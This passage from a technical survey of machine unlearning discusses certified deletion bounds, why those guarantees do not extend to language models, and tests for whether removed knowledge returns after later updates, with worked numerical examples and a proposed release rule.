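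### Letting later training shrink the influence

*Online Learning and Unlearning* (Hu, Schölkopf and Sanyal, 2025) studies a model that learns from one example at a time and receives deletion requests in between. After each deletion, the whole sequence of the model's later outputs must be statistically close to that of a comparison model that skips the deleted examples but takes all the other steps.

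Their passive method uses ordinary gradient descent and adds noise only when a request arrives. Suppose the model learns from an example at step $u$ and has to delete it at step $\tau$:

- Before step $u$, the model and the comparison model are identical.
- At step $u$, only one of them learns from the example, which puts them at most $\Delta$ apart.
- Every later step is the same for both and multiplies the gap by at most $\gamma$.
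- At step $\tau$, the gap is at most $\gamma^{\tau-u}\Delta$, and the method adds noise in proportion.

The gap shrinks if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least $\mu$ in every direction. For the loss $\mu z^2/2$, a step of size $\eta$ changes $z$ to $(1-\eta\mu)z$, so it also multiplies the gap between two models by $1-\eta\mu$. With $\eta=\mu=0.1$, the factor is 0.99, and a gap of 1 falls to 0.37 after 100 steps and to about 0.0066 after 500. A deletion after 500 steps therefore needs only about 1/150 as much noise as one at the start.

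This calculation requires a constant step size. For strongly convex losses, Hu and colleagues' main bound uses shrinking steps of $1/(\mu t)$. Step $t$ then multiplies the gap by $1-1/t$, so between steps $u$ and $\tau$ the gap shrinks only to $u/\tau$ of its size. An example learned at step 500 and deleted at step 1,000 would keep half its influence.

The formula for $\gamma$ leaves out the step size and seems too optimistic. For the loss $\mu z^2/2$, it gives $\gamma=0$, which would mean that one step closes the gap completely, but a permitted step of $1/(2\mu)$ only halves it. Noise based on that value would be too small to support the certificate, so implementations should calculate the shrinkage from the actual step sizes.

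### What the deletions cost in accuracy

Hu and colleagues measure accuracy by regret, the model's total loss minus that of the best fixed model chosen in hindsight. After each deletion, they choose the best fixed model again without the deleted data. The table shows how their regret bounds grow with the number of steps $T$, deletions $k$ and weights $d$, leaving out constants.

| Method | Losses | Regret |
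|---|---|---|
| Passive | Strongly convex | $\log T+k^2+dk^{2.2}/\epsilon$ |
| Passive | Convex | $\sqrt T+k^2+{}$deletion term |
| Active | Strongly convex | $\log T+k^2+kd/\epsilon$ |
| Restart after each deletion | Strongly convex | $k\log T$ |
| Restart after each deletion | Convex | $k\sqrt T$ |

All the bounds for the passive and active methods assume smooth losses with bounded gradients, and a stream of examples fixed in advance. The convex case also requires the total loss to rise at least quadratically away from its minimum. In this case $\gamma$ is 1, so an example's influence may never shrink. Old examples need the most noise to delete because the model learned them with larger steps. For a single deletion, the last term grows with $\sqrt\tau/u$. If the request arrives at step $\tau = 10{,}000$, this ratio is 10 for an example from step $u = 10$ and 0.1 for one from step $u = 1{,}000$.

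Hu and colleagues say their methods beat restarting by a factor of $k$, but this holds only when deletions are few. With 10,000 steps and 20 deletions, the $k^2$ term alone is 400, while $k\log T$ is about 184. In the convex case, $\sqrt T+k^2$ is 500 and $k\sqrt T$ is 2,000, so the passive method could have the better bound if its deletion term is small. These figures are upper bounds that omit constants, so they don't establish which method would do better in practice.

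The active method does more computation at each deletion. It first takes gradient steps on all the data the model has been trained on, to bring the model close to the minimum of the total loss. It then takes steps on the same data without the deleted example and adds noise. This second stage comes from descent-to-delete, an older method for models that start near that minimum. Moving the model there first can reduce the noise required.

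The active method's guarantee requires strong convexity and covers only examples that arrived since the previous deletion. The method's regret bound also requires the losses of all the examples between two deletions to share a minimum that is very close to the overall one. Noisy data would rarely meet that condition.

The method also needs the stored data, and the saving in computation is doubtful. By Hu and colleagues' count, the active method takes a number of steps that grows with $\log\tau$, while retraining takes $\tau$ steps. But each step of the active method uses the gradient of every stored example, while retraining on the stream uses one example per step. The active method could therefore need more gradient computations than retraining.

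### Why the guarantees do not reach language models

A language model's loss is not convex. In directions where it curves downwards, a training step pushes two nearby models apart. For the loss $-\mu z^2/2$, with the same $\eta$ and $\mu$ as before, each step multiplies the gap by 1.01, so an influence of 1 grows to about 145 after 500 steps. A real network's loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others, and these directions change during training. Nobody can currently give a small, reliable bound $\Delta$ for a long training run, and without one nobody can calculate the noise.

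Another condition fails besides strong convexity. The passive method requires each update to depend only on the current weights and the current example, but Adam also uses stored averages of past gradients.

Qiao and colleagues avoid part of the problem. During training, they track how each record changes the path of the weights, and they store a vector that estimates how the final weights would have differed without that record. To delete a record, the provider adds its vector and some noise to the final weights. In the logistic regression test, deletion was more than 90,000 times as fast as retraining.

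The formula does not require convexity, but the error bound contains a factor raised to a power that grows with the length of training. The error is guaranteed to shrink only if that factor is below 1, which Qiao and colleagues show for strongly convex losses. Storage is another obstacle, because each record needs a vector with as many entries as the model has weights. For a million records and a billion weights, the vectors would take up 2 petabytes at 16 bits per entry.

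### Loss from continual learning and loss from unlearning

Even perfect unlearning leaves whatever damage continual learning has done. *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (2026), a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, separates the two. Let $L^*$ be the lowest achievable expected loss, $\theta_r$ a model that learned the same sequence without the deleted data, and $\theta_u$ the unlearned model. In outline, the excess risk after unlearning is

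$$L(\theta_u)-L^*=\underbrace{L(\theta_r)-L^*}_{\text{continual learning}}+\underbrace{L(\theta_u)-L(\theta_r)}_{\text{unlearning}}.$$

If the three losses are 2.00, 2.10 and 2.13, the model's excess risk is 0.13, but a better unlearning method could remove at most 0.03 of it by matching the retrained model. The other 0.10 comes from learning tasks in sequence, and reducing it would take a change such as a better replay buffer.

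In the proof, each later task multiplies a deleted task's contribution by a matrix. Unlearning has to use approximations of these matrices, and the errors build up. In one dimension, if the true factor is 0.90 and the approximation is 0.88, the error is 0.02 after one later task and about 0.07 ($0.349-0.279$) after ten. Errors from one deletion request also carry over into the next.

*The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* compares unlearning with gradients alone and unlearning with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Using the Hessian leaves a smaller unlearning loss, but using only gradients needs almost no extra storage. A full Hessian has $d^2$ entries, or about 62 million for Qiao and colleagues' logistic regression and $10^{18}$ for a model with a billion weights. The paper therefore proposes combining the two approaches to save storage. Its bound on the continual-learning part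 also covers non-convex models, under assumptions it calls mild. However, a bound that holds for a large network can still be too loose to guide a provider.

### Exact deletion with occasional retraining

In *From Adaptive Query Release to Machine Unlearning*, Ullah and Arora (2023) aim for exactly the distribution that retraining would give, and accept that some deletions will trigger retraining. Subtracting a deleted record's gradients would not be enough, because those gradients also affected every later step.

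Their remedy is to train on noisy sums of gradients. If a noisy sum computed with a deleted record could also have occurred without it, the later training steps can be kept. They add enough noise that removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most $\rho$. Ideally, the provider could then keep its current model with probability at least $1-\rho$.

The algorithm arranges the sums in a binary tree. Each leaf holds one record's contribution, and the nodes above hold sums over 2, 4, 8 or more records. The algorithm gets the sum of the first seven records by adding the nodes that cover four, two and one. With 1,024 records, each contribution enters only 11 nodes, whereas it could enter up to 1,024 sums if the algorithm computed each running total separately.

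When someone deletes a record, the algorithm corrects the sums that include it and decides at random whether to keep each stored noisy value. Suppose a sum falls from 10 to 9, the noise has a standard deviation of 5, and the stored value is 12. That value is 90 per cent as likely under the new sum as under the old one, so the algorithm keeps it with probability 0.9. If it rejects a value, it draws a suitable replacement and retrains from that point on.

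For a stream with $V$ deletions, the number of retrainings is at most about $\rho V$, ignoring logarithmic factors, and insertions do not add to it. With $\rho=0.01$ and 1,000 deletions, that suggests at most about 10 retrainings, but with a million records, a factor of $\log_2 n$ would raise the figure to about 200.

A smaller $\rho$ means fewer retrainings but more noise. For smooth convex losses, the excess risk grows roughly as

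$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}+\frac{\sqrt d}{n\rho}.$$

With a million records, 100 weights and $\rho=0.01$, both terms are 0.001. Reducing $\rho$ to 0.001 raises the second term to 0.01. With a billion weights and $\rho=0.01$, the second term would be about 3.2, so the method would be of little use at that size even if the loss were convex.

The guarantee for streams covers the model the provider releases but not the stored tree, which can reveal the order in which records arrived. The guarantee also assumes that all records come from the same distribution and that deletion requests do not depend on the model. The last assumption fails when someone asks for erasure because a chatbot revealed their address.

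### Keeping a deletion budget

Stewart (2025), in *Mo' Memory, Mo' Problems*, handles insertions and deletions with a single algorithm. Both use the same running estimate of the loss's curvature. An insertion moves the weights one way, and a deletion moves them the opposite way and adds noise. The provider sets a total privacy budget $b$ and a maximum number of deletions $m$, and each deletion spends $b/m$. If $S$ is the largest effect a deletion step can have, the noise has standard deviation

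$$\sigma=S\sqrt{\frac{m}{2b}}.$$

Allowing four times as many deletions from the same budget doubles the noise added for each one. If the provider uses them all, the bound on the extra regret, which is proportional to $m\sigma$, grows eightfold. The algorithm rejects any deletion that would exceed the budget and marks the model for retraining.

For strongly convex losses, the rest of the regret grows with $\log T$. Stewart calls this the first such result in certified unlearning, although Hu and colleagues had already derived a logarithmic bound. The only experiment streams handwritten digits into the model without deleting any, so it does not test the deletion budget.

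*Certifiable Machine Unlearning for Linear Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2021) proposes a similar rule based on measurements. After each deletion, the provider checks the model's accuracy on test data and estimates how far its accuracy on the deleted data differs from a retrained model's. The provider retrains if either result crosses a threshold. The difference has to be estimated because measuring it would require retraining. A match in accuracy is much weaker evidence than an $(\epsilon,\delta)$ certificate.

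Under all these rules, the provider tracks accumulated error and retrains when it reaches a set limit. Suppose a provider uses Stewart's method with a small convex model, a budget of $b=0.01$ and at most ten deletions. By the standard conversion, this gives $\epsilon\approx0.69$ with $\delta=10^{-5}$. The provider also lets deletions raise the average loss by up to 0.050. Each deletion uses 0.006 of that allowance, and each month's new data restores 0.010.

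| Time | Deletions | Deletions left in the budget | Loss allowance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of January | 3 | 7 | 0.042 |
| End of February | 2 | 5 | 0.040 |
| End of March | 4 | 1 | 0.026 |
| April, after one request | 1 | 0 | 0.020 |

The next request in April would exceed the privacy budget, though the model still has 40 per cent of its loss allowance. New data can improve accuracy but cannot restore the privacy budget. The provider therefore retrains without any of the records from the eleven requests and resets both the privacy budget and the loss allowance.

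To retrain only once a year with 100 requests, the provider would need about 3.2 times as much noise in each deletion, or a budget ten times as large, which would raise $\epsilon$ to about 2.2. A language-model provider could track accuracy in the same way, but it has no valid bound $S$ for calculating the noise, so its privacy accounting would be meaningless.

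## Checking a removal after every model update

Nobody can yet compute a useful certificate for a language model, so a provider has to test after every update whether a removal still holds. If removed answers return, the cause may be re-emergence or re-teaching, and a retrained control that receives the same update helps distinguish the two.

### The procedure

1. Before unlearning, record how often the model gives the answers to be removed, how well it answers questions about retained data, and how it scores on general benchmarks.
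2. Unlearn, then run the same tests on the unlearned model and the control.
3. Train both models on the real update, with the same data and settings.
4. Run the tests on both again.
5. Subtract the control's score on the removed answers from the unlearned model's score.

Suppose the unlearned model gives 10 per cent of the removed answers before the March update and 35 per cent after it, while the control goes from 10 to 12 per cent. The control gained only 2 points from the new data, so about 23 of the 25 points that the unlearned model gained come from incomplete removal. With 400 test questions, the 95 per cent margin of error on the 23-point estimate is about 6 points.

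The two models don't have to start level. Let $a_0$ and $a_1$ be the unlearned model's scores before and after the update, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ the control's. Then

$$a_1-c_1=(a_0-c_0)+\big[(a_1-a_0)-(c_1-c_0)\big].$$

The bracketed term is the leakage, which is how much more the unlearned model's score rose than the control's. If the control had started at 4 per cent, the final gap would still be 23 points, but 6 of them would have been visible before the update and the other 17 would be leakage. Leakage alone is a poor basis for a release decision, because a model that forgot nothing can also have low leakage. A model that scored 60 per cent both before and after the update would have a leakage of −2 points.

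Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, studied this kind of recovery in image classifiers. Accuracy on the forgotten images rose from around 50 per cent to nearly 100 after fine-tuning on the retain set alone. Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, credit them with the idea of applying the same update to the retrained model.

The control is also useful before any update. *Not Every Subject Should Stay* (2026), which studies removing people's clips from a model that recognises engagement, notes that an edit can damage predictions about the removed people without bringing the model closer to the retrained control. Average scores can also match when the two models behave differently. If the control answers a question about Alice correctly but not one about Bob, and the unlearned model does the reverse, both score 50 per cent. *Rectifying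 Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) therefore recommends comparing the unlearned and retrained models on each record, and finds that tests on random samples tend to understate privacy leaks.

### When a full control costs too much

Mandal and Gottwald trained controls from scratch for their digit and face models but not for their largest image generator, because doing so would have cost too much. The provider of a large language model would also have to apply every later update to the control, which doubles the computation for each update.

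A small control model takes less compute to train than a full-size one. The provider trains it without the forget set, applies the March update and counts how many of the removed answers the model learns. A larger model may infer more of those answers from the same update, and the provider could mistake the extra answers for incomplete removal. The small control also doesn't measure how well unlearning worked on the large model.

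If the records are recent, a model that predates them can serve as a rough control. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) used Phi-1.5, which predates TOFU and so cannot have learned about its invented authors. When they fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about these authors, its accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly. The gain could not have been recovered knowledge, and they attribute it to spurious correlations between questions about different people. But their set has ten questions per author, so unless they split it by author, the model may also have learned some relevant facts from the fine-tuning questions.

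With synthetic facts, a provider can make the comparison within a single model. It could add 400 invented birthdays to the training data, unlearn them, and hold out another 400 that the model never sees. After the update, the model's score on the unseen birthdays measures how well it can do by guessing and being familiar with the question format. A higher score on the unlearned birthdays suggests incomplete removal. The comparison cannot show what an update teaches about real people, because no update mentions the invented ones. Synthetic facts may also be easier to remove than real ones.

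### Fine-tuning on some of the removed facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, developed a test that needs no retrained model if the facts are chosen well. The tester collects facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the exact years of unrelated events, and applies unlearning to all of them. The tester then fine-tunes the model on some of the facts, $T$, and asks it about the rest, $V$. Learning $T$ cannot teach the model $V$, so above-chance accuracy on $V$ must come from information still in the weights after unlearning.

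Their definition of removal is strict. If $Y$ is the answer to a question and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning, the information is gone only if

$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Had the World Health Organization been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the unlearned weights should not be predictably different.

They tested Llama 3 8B on events of the 20th century, subjects from MMLU, a version of WMDP with overlapping questions taken out, and invented birthdays. Each run used 628 questions for $T$ and 157 for $V$. The unlearning methods were gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and training on incorrect answers. Unlearning used plain text, while the fine-tuning and the test used multiple-choice questions. The recovery rate is

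$$\frac{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the unlearned model after training on }T}{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the original model after training on }T}.$$

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent with every method, at settings that reduced retained accuracy by no more than 5 per cent. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce retained accuracy on the events test to 25 per cent, fine-tuning recovered most of the removed years.

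The recovery rate makes removal look somewhat worse than it is, because guessing among four choices scores 25 per cent. If the original model scored 75 per cent, complete removal would still give a rate of 33 per cent. A rate of 88 per cent would mean an accuracy of 66 per cent. That is 82 per cent of the way from guessing to the original score, so most of the information would still be there.

The birthdays, which the model had learned by fine-tuning, gave a different result. Recovery stayed high after RMU but was below 35 per cent for the other two methods, close to the rate expected from guessing. To check that the birthdays were independent, Deeb and Roger also took a model that had never seen any of them and trained it on $T$, and it reached at most 31.2 per cent on $V$. The contrast with pretraining facts comes from one synthetic dataset, but it is a good reason not to trust a pass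 on synthetic facts alone, which is less informative than a failure.

The researchers deliberately hid some knowledge in a model to check that the test could find it. They taught the model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of those birthdays by training only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays was 35 per cent, and fine-tuning on some of them quickly raised accuracy on the others to 83 per cent.

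The test might miss facts that a model hides in separate places, so a pass does not prove removal. It also does not suit capabilities such as coding, which nobody can divide into independent facts. The facts must be independent in practice, and Feng and colleagues' result with Phi-1.5 shows that this is easy to get wrong. A tester should run the same fine-tuning on a model that never knew the facts, as Deeb and Roger did with the birthdays.

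*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes instead measuring how quickly a model relearns the forget set itself. Deeb and Roger object that relearning speed has no reliable baseline, and that some methods slow fine-tuning without removing anything. A retrained control would supply the baseline but would not fix the second problem.

### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

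*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) classifies forgetting by whether it is catastrophic and whether it is reversible. Forgetting is catastrophic if performance collapses on the retain set as well as the forget set, and reversible if brief fine-tuning restores performance on the forget set. Ideally, forgetting is irreversible and non-catastrophic, so the model permanently loses what it learned from the forget set and still performs well on everything else.

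They also look at the model's activations, using four measures:

- PCA similarity compares the main direction in which a layer's activations vary before and after unlearning.
- PCA shift measures how far the layer's average activation has moved.
- Centred kernel alignment scores how well the overall arrangement of the activations has survived, from 0 to 1.
- Fisher information shows which weights the model's predictions are most sensitive to.

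The mean PCA distance averages the length of the shift over all layers. If a two-layer model has shifts of $(3,4)$ and $(0,1)$, the lengths are 5 and 1, so the mean distance is 3.

After a single unlearning request, forgetting was mostly shallow. Gradient ascent reduced Yi-6B's accuracy on a forget set of scientific abstracts and code from 78.9 per cent to between 58.2 and 65.4, depending on the learning rate. One round of fine-tuning on the forget set restored most of the lost accuracy for all the methods tested, and unlearning had barely changed the activations. The paper describes the loss of retained accuracy as only 2 to 5 per cent, but its results for gradient ascent show losses of 11.5 to 16 points.

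Repeated unlearning requests produced both kinds of collapse. The table shows Yi-6B after 100 requests using gradient ascent, and again after fine-tuning on all the forget sets together. Before unlearning, accuracy was 78.9 per cent on the forget set and 65.5 per cent on the retain set.

| Learning rate | Forget set, unlearned | Retain set, unlearned | PCA distance, unlearned | Forget set, relearned | Retain set, relearned |
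|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8 | 14.4 | 9.6 | 80.8 | 65.2 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1 | 6.2 | 11.5 | 80.0 | 65.0 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 133.2 | 2.1 | 1.8 |

All three unlearned models looked ruined, but two recovered almost completely after fine-tuning. The PCA distance distinguished those two from the third before any fine-tuning, so it is a useful warning sign. It can't yet be used as a pass mark, because the researchers say that thresholds depend on the method and the task.

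This kind of reversibility is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than recovery on held-out facts. Fine-tuning on the forget set teaches the data again, so a model that had lost them could relearn them. Several models ended up above the original accuracy, one at 83.8 per cent. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning may have improved the model's representations, but extra training on the forget set is a simpler explanation. Fine-tuning a retrained control in the same way would help to settle this.

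The researchers found one apparent case of the ideal, using a method that updates only influential weights. After 50 requests, accuracy on the forget set was 37.8 per cent, and fine-tuning on half of the retain set raised it only to 46.9 per cent. But unlearning had also lowered accuracy on the retain set by 9.6 points, and the fine-tuning data included none of the forget set. In their main experiments, including a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

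### Leakage in knowledge graphs

Fazel and colleagues used a full control to study models small enough to retrain in minutes. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as (Mira Holt, born in, Tartu). An embedding model represents each person, place and relation by a row of numbers, and computes a score from a triple's three rows. In TransE, one of the models they tested, the score is

$$d=\|h+r-t\|_1,$$

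where $h$, $r$ and $t$ are the rows for Holt, "born in" and Tartu, with $h$ and $t$ scaled to length one. A low score means the model treats the triple as likely.

They deleted a tenth of the training facts and then trained the models further on other true facts. Even the control improved on the deleted facts, because facts in a graph help predict one another. So they measured leakage, using the bracketed term in the formula above. Their scores are mean reciprocal ranks, where a correct answer ranked first counts as 1 and one ranked fourth as 0.25. The table gives the TransE results for two graphs, with leakage also shown as a percentage of the knowledge that retraining would have erased.

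| Unlearning method | FB15k-237: leakage | Per cent of erased knowledge | CoDEx-L: leakage | Per cent of erased knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphDPO | 0.044 | 76.1 | 0.052 | 31.3 |
| ZeroFisher | 0.074 | 129.0 | 0.108 | 64.5 |
| KAU | 0.022 | 37.5 | 0.021 | 12.8 |

Leakage can exceed 100 per cent because an unlearning method can push performance on the removed facts below the control's level before the update, and recovery back to that level also counts as leakage.

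KAU is the researchers' own method. It chooses the edit by predicting what later training will do to it. It draws a sample of retained facts and plausible new ones, estimates how training on them would move the rows, and requires each deleted fact to stay forgotten both before and after that movement. The predicted movement is

$$\Delta\theta=-\Phi^\top(\Phi\Phi^\top+\sigma I)^{-1}r.$$

Here $\Phi$ contains the gradients of the sampled facts' scores, $r$ measures how much the edit has worsened those scores, and $\sigma$ is smaller for a longer update. In a simplified linear version, a fraction $\sigma/(\lambda+\sigma)$ of the edit remains in a direction where the sampled facts have strength $\lambda$. With $\sigma=1$, 10 per cent remains where $\lambda=9$ and 80 per cent where $\lambda=0.25$. KAU therefore favours directions with small $\lambda$.

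In a separate comparison at similar forgetting strength, leakage was 0.0111 with the full method and 0.0250 without the prediction. With the best substitute, a variant of SAM, it was 0.0150. Adding SAM or TAR to GraphDPO reduced its leakage by at most 11 per cent.

The method depends on each fact having only three rows, which keeps the calculation small. In a language model, facts share most of the weights, so the same prediction would be much harder to compute. Retraining on CoDEx-L took about four minutes, compared with 13 seconds for KAU, so a provider with a graph of that size could retrain instead.

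Fazel and colleagues' method for choosing an update is easier to copy. They tried 48 training configurations, picked the one with the highest leakage on half of the test facts, and reported its leakage on the other half. This finds a bad case, and using separate halves keeps the selection from inflating the reported leakage.

### False passes and false alarms

A damaged model can pass a test of forgetting because it answers nothing well. Two of the collapsed models in the table above would have passed any such test, yet they recovered almost fully. Xu and colleagues report that prompts, worked examples and compressing the weights did not bring back such models' answers, so only fine-tuning exposed what was left. Tests for traces of the training data can instead give false alarms. In the model that never recovered, one such test's score rose from 26.1 to 74.5 after fine-tuning, although the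 model got only 2.1 per cent of the forget set right.

The question format can also change the result. Feng and colleagues placed an optimised string of tokens before each WMDP question to try to draw out unlearned biology. Accuracy was 53.9 per cent when they compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but 26.3 per cent when the model wrote out its answer. The scoring method may matter less than the question format. When Yoon and colleagues scored the same written answers by keyword, by similarity of meaning and with GPT-4o as judge, the keyword scores had correlations above 0.99 with the other two. A provider should therefore test different question formats before comparing scoring methods.

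Feng and colleagues also warn that an optimised prompt can itself give a model information. When they developed a prompt on a model that had memorised the test answers, it raised an unmodified model's score from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent. A prompt developed without access to those answers can add much less.

The learning rate matters whenever the check involves fine-tuning. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), harmless fine-tuning restored knowledge most effectively at rates between 0.0000001 and 0.000001, and harmful fine-tuning at rates about ten times higher. The check may miss hidden knowledge if the rate is too low to bring it back, or so high that it damages the model first. Deeb and Roger tried six rates and kept the best. With a wider search, they also recovered information from a model protected by RepNoise. The provider of a hosted model should first use the settings of its real update, since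 the removal has to survive that update.

Testing only the latest request misses earlier removals that have weakened, as happened over 100 requests in ICU-Bench. Averaging over all requests can also hide the problem. If accuracy on questions about one person out of a hundred rises from 10 to 90 per cent, the overall average rises by only 0.8 points. The provider therefore needs questions about every past request, which raises the same privacy problem as keeping records for repeated unlearning. It should at least store those questions separately from the training data.

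### A rule for each release

The provider should set its limits before it sees the results. As an illustration, it might allow a final gap of 5 points from the control and a loss of 1 point on retained questions. The decision could then follow this rule:

- **Pass** if the upper end of the 95 per cent interval for the gap is within 5 points in every question format, both for the latest request and for each group of earlier ones, and utility is within its limit.
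- **Repeat the unlearning** if the gap is too large but utility is acceptable, then run every test again, including those for earlier requests.
- **Hold the release** if utility is outside its limit or a second attempt fails. The provider can go back to a checkpoint from before the data arrived, or retrain.

One person's records may yield only a handful of questions, too few for a useful interval. The provider should individually check any removed answer that the model gives but the control does not.

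In the March example, the 23-point gap calls for another round of unlearning. Suppose that brings the model down to 14 per cent, with the control still at 12. With 400 questions, the interval for the gap extends to about 6.7 points, so the model still fails. With the same scores on 1,000 questions, the upper end would be just under 5 points and the model would pass. A provider with too few questions should write more before it unlearns again, because another run could damage the model for no reason.

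Without a control, the provider can compare the scores before and after the update and treat the whole rise as incomplete removal, unless an older or smaller model also learns the answers. This will sometimes lead to unnecessary unlearning. An open-weight release should also have to pass the held-out-facts test where the removed material allows it, because other people will keep training the model. A hosted model doesn't need that test if the provider repeats the release check after every update.
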